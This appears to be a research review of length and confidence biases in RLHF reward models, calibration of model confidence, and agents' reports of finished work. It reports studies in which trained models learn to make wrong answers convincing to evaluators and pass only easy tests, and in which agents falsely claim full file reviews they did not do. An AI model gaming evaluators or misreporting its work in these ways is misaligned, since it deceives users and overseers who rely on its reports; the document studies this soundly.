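"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text than training on length did, yet won only 48% of the time.

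In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt. They reported that it reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with length control, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Newer preference data did not remove the length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, although its training data had no explicit preference for long answers. The paper's proposed correction did better than the alternatives tested, but lowered the correlation only to 0.468. Repeated training can make such biases worse. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that when a model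 repeatedly generates new answers and learns from preferences over them, the favoured features build up from round to round. Keeping the mix of features close to that in the original human preferences reduced both this build-up and length bias.

A biased reward can also make responses shorter. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned score as the reward and subtracted a different amount of its estimated dependence on length in each of four training runs. Long responses were correct less often in the data behind the score, so the uncorrected reward favoured short ones, and the model's responses shrank by 35.2%. They grew by 33.6% with the full correction and changed by −4.2% and +12.8% with the two intermediate corrections. In each run, the model followed the length trend that remained in the reward.

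### Training on human approval

A reader might notice that the answers have become padded. Wen and colleagues asked whether training can also produce errors that people miss. They first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, and had the model choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They also used APPS, a set of programming problems averaging 34 tests each.

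The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they first watched people check code. These evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

They then gave evaluators 250 questions from each task, with answers from before and after training, and did not tell them which model had written each answer. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

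| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but afterward they could pass all three to five. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's attempt at the same problem looked worse but passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper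 functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

Later work has greatly weakened the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In about 86–88% of the examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and a reward model that could score only how an argument sounded would still reward persuasion.

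Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the passages again, accuracy hardly improved but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning probably mattered too. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

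*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators can't check a long article for every answer. Much human feedback does work that way, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either choice. The reading experiment is decent evidence about rewards that can't depend on correctness, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

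The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The model was rewarded for passing a few simple tests, a stand-in that people really use, and it learned to pass them without solving more problems.

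### Biases in current reward models

Developers have curated their preference data to reduce length bias, and some seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* reports padding experiments in which four current reward models marked down correct solutions for being verbose, and links this to training data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. When the longer answer is the right one, such a reward model may now prefer a short wrong answer.

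All four reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, as did the older DeBERTa, which had favoured verbose solutions. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, every reward model gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. Training a language model on such scores therefore rewards it for leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

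Agreement with the user was another source of error. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and their scores correlated weakly (about 0.1 on average) with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models.

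To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues work on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. For length, they collect activations h for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p associated with verbosity. They then remove that direction from the activation of any new answer before the reward model scores it:

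h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely.

The length correction lowers general accuracy only slightly. The average score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new arithmetic problems. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A large gain couldn't be expected because the bias was already small.

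Confidence was harder to correct, because it can be a real sign that an answer is correct. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct options and checked whether each reward model preferred higher labels on the questions it got right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The method failed for agreement with users, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how well the corrections work on essays or advice.

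### When a correction moves the bias

A correction can succeed on the feature it targets and still make the trained model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, describes how training pressure can move from the corrected feature to another. Its theory starts from an audit, a test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers. The paper approximates the reward as a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, then subtracts the length term. On the audit answers, this reduces the weight on length to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

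The training that follows uses the model's own answers, in which the features may be related differently. Suppose, to simplify, that the starting model's answers vary in length and confidence according to a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the reward has weights c on the two features. From the formula for the trained model given earlier, training shifts the average features by

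Σc/β.

With β = 1 and a reward weight and variance of 1 for each feature, training raises length and confidence by 1 each if they are uncorrelated in the model's answers. Removing the length term then leaves confidence at +1 and length at 0, as the developer wanted. But if longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because hedges add words, the result changes. With a covariance of −0.5, the original reward raises each feature by only 0.5, because rewarding one lowers the other. Removing the length term makes length fall by 0.5 and confidence rise by 1, twice as much as before, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged.

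The audit can't distinguish these cases, since its answers, the reward and the correction are the same in both. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which every possible audit score is identical, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each audit answer. The correction still has a different outcome for each model. They classify the outcomes by how the trained model's true quality and its other unwanted features change.

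| True quality after the correction | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

To find out which outcome has occurred, researchers have to measure both changes on answers from models trained with the original rewards and models trained with the corrected ones.

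The researchers tested the idea by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward equal to a current reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change between those two settings. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

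The experiment does not show that the change in confidence contributed to the lost accuracy. The length penalty may have removed text that the model needs to reach the right answer, which would have lowered accuracy even if confidence had stayed the same. The rise in confidence was also small, and the result comes from one small model and one reward model. A shift towards confidence is still plausible, because shorter answers leave less room for hedges and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. Agreement with users did not change significantly, even though in a separate analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models, those endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

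Published corrections have a related problem. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that adjusts each answer's score by the typical reward for answers of the same length. When they pooled answers to different prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, the answers selected for arithmetic problems became 3.6 points less accurate. The direction-removal method from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

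Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, where the bias moves to another feature. Twelve reported better results from trained or selected outputs, but not what happened to a full set of other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections with short training runs, or by selecting among many answers, using at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and agreement with users. Even if these tests found no substitution, the bias could still have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

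Overcorrection can happen even when length is the only feature involved. If some prompts call for a long answer, a reward that gives no credit for length loses information about quality on those prompts. Singhal and colleagues saw a sign of this when they balanced their preference data by length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On Stack, accuracy also fell, but the language model trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers that LLM judges preferred 57% of the time. *CoLD* (2025) reports that in mathematical reasoning, a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them more correct, and could lower accuracy, possibly because it removed useful steps along with redundant ones.

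Developers can check whether a correction was merely too strong by subtracting only a fraction of the length term, training with several fractions, and comparing true quality, as Lamparth and colleagues suggest. If some fraction does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed information that was useful in the reward, and weakening it won't solve the problem.

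### Rewarding verified outcomes

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with rewards for true correctness instead of a stand-in. A reading answer earned a reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the stand-in rewards. For programs, evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated.

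This is good evidence that the stand-in rewards, rather than reinforcement learning as such, made wrong answers more convincing. An evaluator who looked only at approval would have ranked the models trained on stand-ins higher. Learned rewards can still improve correctness. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose by 23 points once the reward model and the language model were both given the whole passage.

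Rewarding outcomes improves only what the check covers. In the reading task, the reward depended on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. The arguments remained generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, so a more accurate model was not much easier to supervise. In programming, the harmful reward also came from real tests, but there were too few of them. A check that covers two easy cases out of 34 is a stand-in for the rest, and a model trained on all 34 could still learn to fail on a case outside that set.

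Many tasks have no such check. Wen and colleagues note that the best available standard is often the judgement of experts working without time limits, which costs too much to collect for every training example. Developers who want better advice or clearer explanations therefore still need a learned reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect developers to correct this reward repeatedly as new biases appear, and each correction can introduce another bias.

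## Stated confidence compared with results

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so training a model on those scores may make it sound sure whether or not it is likely to be right. Researchers can test this by comparing confidence with checked results, but they use "confidence" for three different signals.

A confident tone comes from wording, such as "this fixes the bug" instead of "this might fix the bug". A stated probability is a number, such as "85%", that the model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. Researchers calculate a computed probability from the model's outputs, without asking it how confident it is. Language models assign a probability to every token they could write next, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of "B". They can also ask the question ten times and count how often the model answers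 "B". A model that answers "B" in six of ten attempts might still state 95% confidence each time.

### Calibration and discrimination

With good calibration, about 70% of the answers that a model rates at 70% are correct, while good discrimination, which AUROC measures, means that correct answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error:

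ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |p_b − y_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, p_b is the mean stated probability in the bin and y_b is the share of its answers that are correct. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability pᵢ and the result yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right and states 60% every time. All ten answers fall in one bin, where the mean stated probability and the share correct are both 0.6, so the ECE is a perfect 0. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because the model gives right and wrong answers the same probability. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24.

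Now suppose the model states 90% for the six correct answers and 70% for the four wrong ones. The ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. But the AUROC is 1, and a user who rejected every answer rated below 80% would catch all the errors. The Brier score improves to 0.20 because it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

Because ECE is an average, a low value can also hide large errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 on a test of mathematical proofs, but at one level of confidence, the model's confidence and accuracy differed by 0.75.

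### Coding agents that estimate their chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each one. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success.

Before the run, this estimator had the task description and could read the code but not run or change it. During the run, it was given the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a second version of the review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Each cell below gives the mean estimate, the AUROC and the ECE.

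| | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, 0.62, 0.35 | 99%, 0.53, 0.77 | 64%, 0.64, 0.38 |
| At 75% of the steps | 47%, 0.53, 0.19 | 67%, 0.64, 0.54 | 17%, 0.52, 0.21 |
| Ordinary review | 73%, 0.58, 0.42 | 77%, 0.51, 0.66 | 61%, 0.55, 0.37 |
| Bug-hunting review | 61%, 0.55, 0.30 | 62%, 0.57, 0.53 | 47%, 0.64, 0.24 |

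Eleven of the twelve mean estimates were too high. The Gemini agent solved 22% of the tasks, but the reviewer's mean estimate was 77%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or more, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

For all three models, estimates made before the run distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the estimator had less information. None of the three differences is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC, for example, was 0.64 before the run (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 afterwards (0.42 to 0.67).

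Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For one change to a web browser, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% before the run because the agent would need the exact name of an obscure setting. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the AUROCs don't show whether a model was judging the attempt or the task's difficulty. But an estimate made before the run can reflect only difficulty, and if it ranks the results about as well as a review does, the reviewer probably learned little from the patch.

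Asking reviewers to look for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error of the estimates made before or after the run. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed. The patch added a field to a library catalogue's search, but the reviewer asked to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance. For Gemini and Claude, the request lowered estimates more on failed attempts than on successful ones, though the difference was not significant. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

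For GPT, the bug-hunting request lowered estimates by almost the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), so it added no information about which patches worked. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, much better than the 0.30 from bug hunting. But because the original estimates were so poor at separating successes from failures, the corrected ones would mostly stay close to 35%. A team could use them to estimate how many patches would fail, but not which ones.

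Estimates made after 75% of the steps had an even lower ECE for GPT and Claude, for a similar reason. Confidence fell during most runs, which brought average confidence closer to the true success rate, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs.

In an earlier experiment, confidence moved in the opposite direction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Claude models for an estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. All were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. These estimates came from the agent doing the task rather than a separate one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent may tend to justify an action it has committed to. Four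 of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their answers than after the first tool call, so early estimates are not always better.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Both still predicted success too often after seeing their own failures. Sonnet 3.5 profited by becoming more cautious, but it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do.

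### Models released in 2026

GPT-4's technical report was the last from a major developer to include calibration curves, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). Most recent figures therefore come from outside researchers, who use very different tasks.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell real faces from generated ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to spot false statements in other models' text. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had a model attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry.

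In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had agents answer 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, three times each. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting them. The table shows mean stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Generated portraits | +0.1 |
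| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents (agent) | +15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | +51.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Generated portraits | −5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents (agent) | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | MMMU-Pro | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | False statements | +16 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, two sets (agent) | +13 and +15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks, two sets (agent) | +38 and +41 |

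The gap between stated confidence and results depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits but far too confident about documents. The gap was largest for the conjectures, partly because of how the researchers built the test. The model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and choosing this way favours problems whose estimates are too high. It predicted a 61.7% success rate and resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by stating 10.3% for every problem.

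In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 of its answers when the folder held only relevant documents, and 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5 rated 97 answers in that range, 94.8% of them correct, and 20 in the 80s, 65% of them correct. Grouping the answers by Sánchez's four confidence ranges gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6 Sol's true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

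ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had a minute per question and internet access. Five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367, although it was newer than most of the others.

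Stated confidence can also differ between models without helping to judge individual answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess writers' ages. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence still differed consistently between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had answered.

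### Hedges and numbers

A model can express different levels of confidence about the same question in words and in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one where a stamp is in one of three cases and the clues rule out only one of them. On 300 puzzles that the clues did not settle, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, but chose 5 80% of the time when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The result comes from one small model without step-by-step reasoning, but the puzzles were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers asked.

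Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar ordering across 23 versions of open models. To turn hedges into probabilities, they asked seven to ten people per language what range each phrase suggested, and the ranges for English phrases averaged 23 points wide. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. On free-form answers, calibration was very poor for both token probabilities (ECE 0.54) and hedges (0.49). Token probabilities may have done worse there because they partly measure how natural the wording is.

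A model might use hedges consistently even if people misread them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they calculated how often a model's other samples agreed with its sentences containing that hedge. If the figure for "probably" were 80% on every dataset, a reader could learn what the model's "probably" means.

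The figures were fairly stable within a dataset but shifted between datasets, and different hedges had similar values. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of hedges on one dataset correlated at 0.88 with the ranking on another, but this fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences. Whether a sentence is hedged therefore gives some information about how consistent that model's answers are, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" gives much less. These results measure consistency, so they don't show how often the hedged sentences were true.

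### Training for calibrated probabilities

Developers can make stated confidence more informative by rewarding it when it matches the results. In ordinary training on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it loses nothing by guessing with full confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability, the reward is

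R = y − (q − y)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 70%, and one with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.16 if it states 40%. Stating 90% for the weaker answer would lower its expected reward to about −0.09.

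Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant passages removed. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Training with the new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03, and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward.

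On six unfamiliar datasets, the ECE averaged 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 with no training. The AUROC held up better, at 0.68, so the trained model's confidence still ranked answers on new subjects about as well as before, but its percentages were no longer accurate. It also often gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A team using such a model in a new field would need checked examples from that field to correct the percentages.

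Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks, rewarding estimates that matched the outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Much of this came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs had more steps, and the model's mean estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

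After training, the agent's confidence better separated successful from failed attempts in the first three steps, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. On tasks with both successful and failed attempts, its confidence distinguished them no better than before training. In a second environment, there was a small gain in the early steps.

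Hathidara also compared trained confidence with a simpler predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output. In recorded runs from three environments, the simpler predictor had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Trained confidence did better only in the third, with AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so these results don't show how well trained confidence works on unfamiliar agent tasks.

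Later methods use more of the model's work. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning to the training signal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trained a simple predictor on features of whole agent runs that did better than standard methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success more accurately from a model's internal activity than from its visible output, though only in small open models.

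### Agreement across repeated samples

Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers requires no special training. If a model gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, its computed confidence is 80%. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, this measure was better calibrated than either hedges or stated percentages. Damani and colleagues combined agreement with trained confidence by weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence, and found this more accurate than a simple majority vote.

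Checking whether repeated attempts agree can reveal errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer every time. Such misconceptions may be more common on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has less relevant knowledge. For agents, ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, and deciding whether two different patches agree can be as hard as checking one of them.

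Using several companies' models helps only if they make different mistakes. Models from six companies tended to fail the same questions in Sánchez's set. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grader's errors.

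## Claims of finished work compared with the record

Agents seldom estimate the probability that their work is correct unless asked. They usually finish by reporting what they did and how it turned out, and either part of the report can be false. An agent may say that it read 240 files when it opened one, or that a refund went through when the database has no record of it. The first claim is about the agent's actions, so evaluators can disprove it from a log of tool calls without knowing whether the work was good. To disprove the second, which is about the result, they have to check the result itself.

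Rewarding only the result leaves false claims about actions uncorrected. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent's two attempts to deliver audio clips. The system rejected the first delivery in both attempts. In one, the agent acknowledged the error, and in the other, it reported that it had delivered the clips. The agent later delivered the clips properly in both attempts, and both earned the full reward because the automatic check looked only at the final state.

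### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests agents' claims about their own actions. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and report how it scoped the review. Three collections contain code (100, 100 and 221 files), one contains 240 mathematical proofs, and one contains 519 documents about a software team's planned work. Each collection fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested, so those models could have read every file. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

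To measure what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines unique to each file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or had a subagent (a second agent that it starts for part of the work) read it. The test is lenient because one line is enough, though seeing only the file's name didn't count.

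Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge compared the agent's report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files.

| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
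| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |
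| All | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete run misleading if it claims a full review or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 622 reports were misleading, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had touched only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported its incomplete work honestly, telling the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming the largest group it had not read.

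The order of the models depends on how one treats reports that neither claim a full review nor disclose that it was incomplete. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review less often than any other model, but 54 of its reports did neither. Claude Opus 5 had no such reports, but it falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, and most of its disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a full review or just not mentioned the gap. This consistency doesn't show that a person would have chosen the same labels. The 67.9% figure doesn't depend on the judge.

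To test whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, didn't mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

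Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% otherwise. The four groups contain different mixes of tasks, so coverage doesn't fully explain the gaps between them. Task mix probably explains part of the result in the last row, because many of the honest reports came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

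An agent's claim that it has reviewed everything is therefore poor evidence that it has. Even if all 366 runs that touched every file had claimed a full review, only 366 of 775 claims (47%) would have been true. Some would be true only in a weak sense, since 17.8% of those runs read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a file without checking it. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. The runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Nobody can refute that claim from the log, because the model did have the file.

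A second experiment tested whether more reading leads to better reviews. Six of the models did the same tasks another 1,200 times. The prompt required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
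| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

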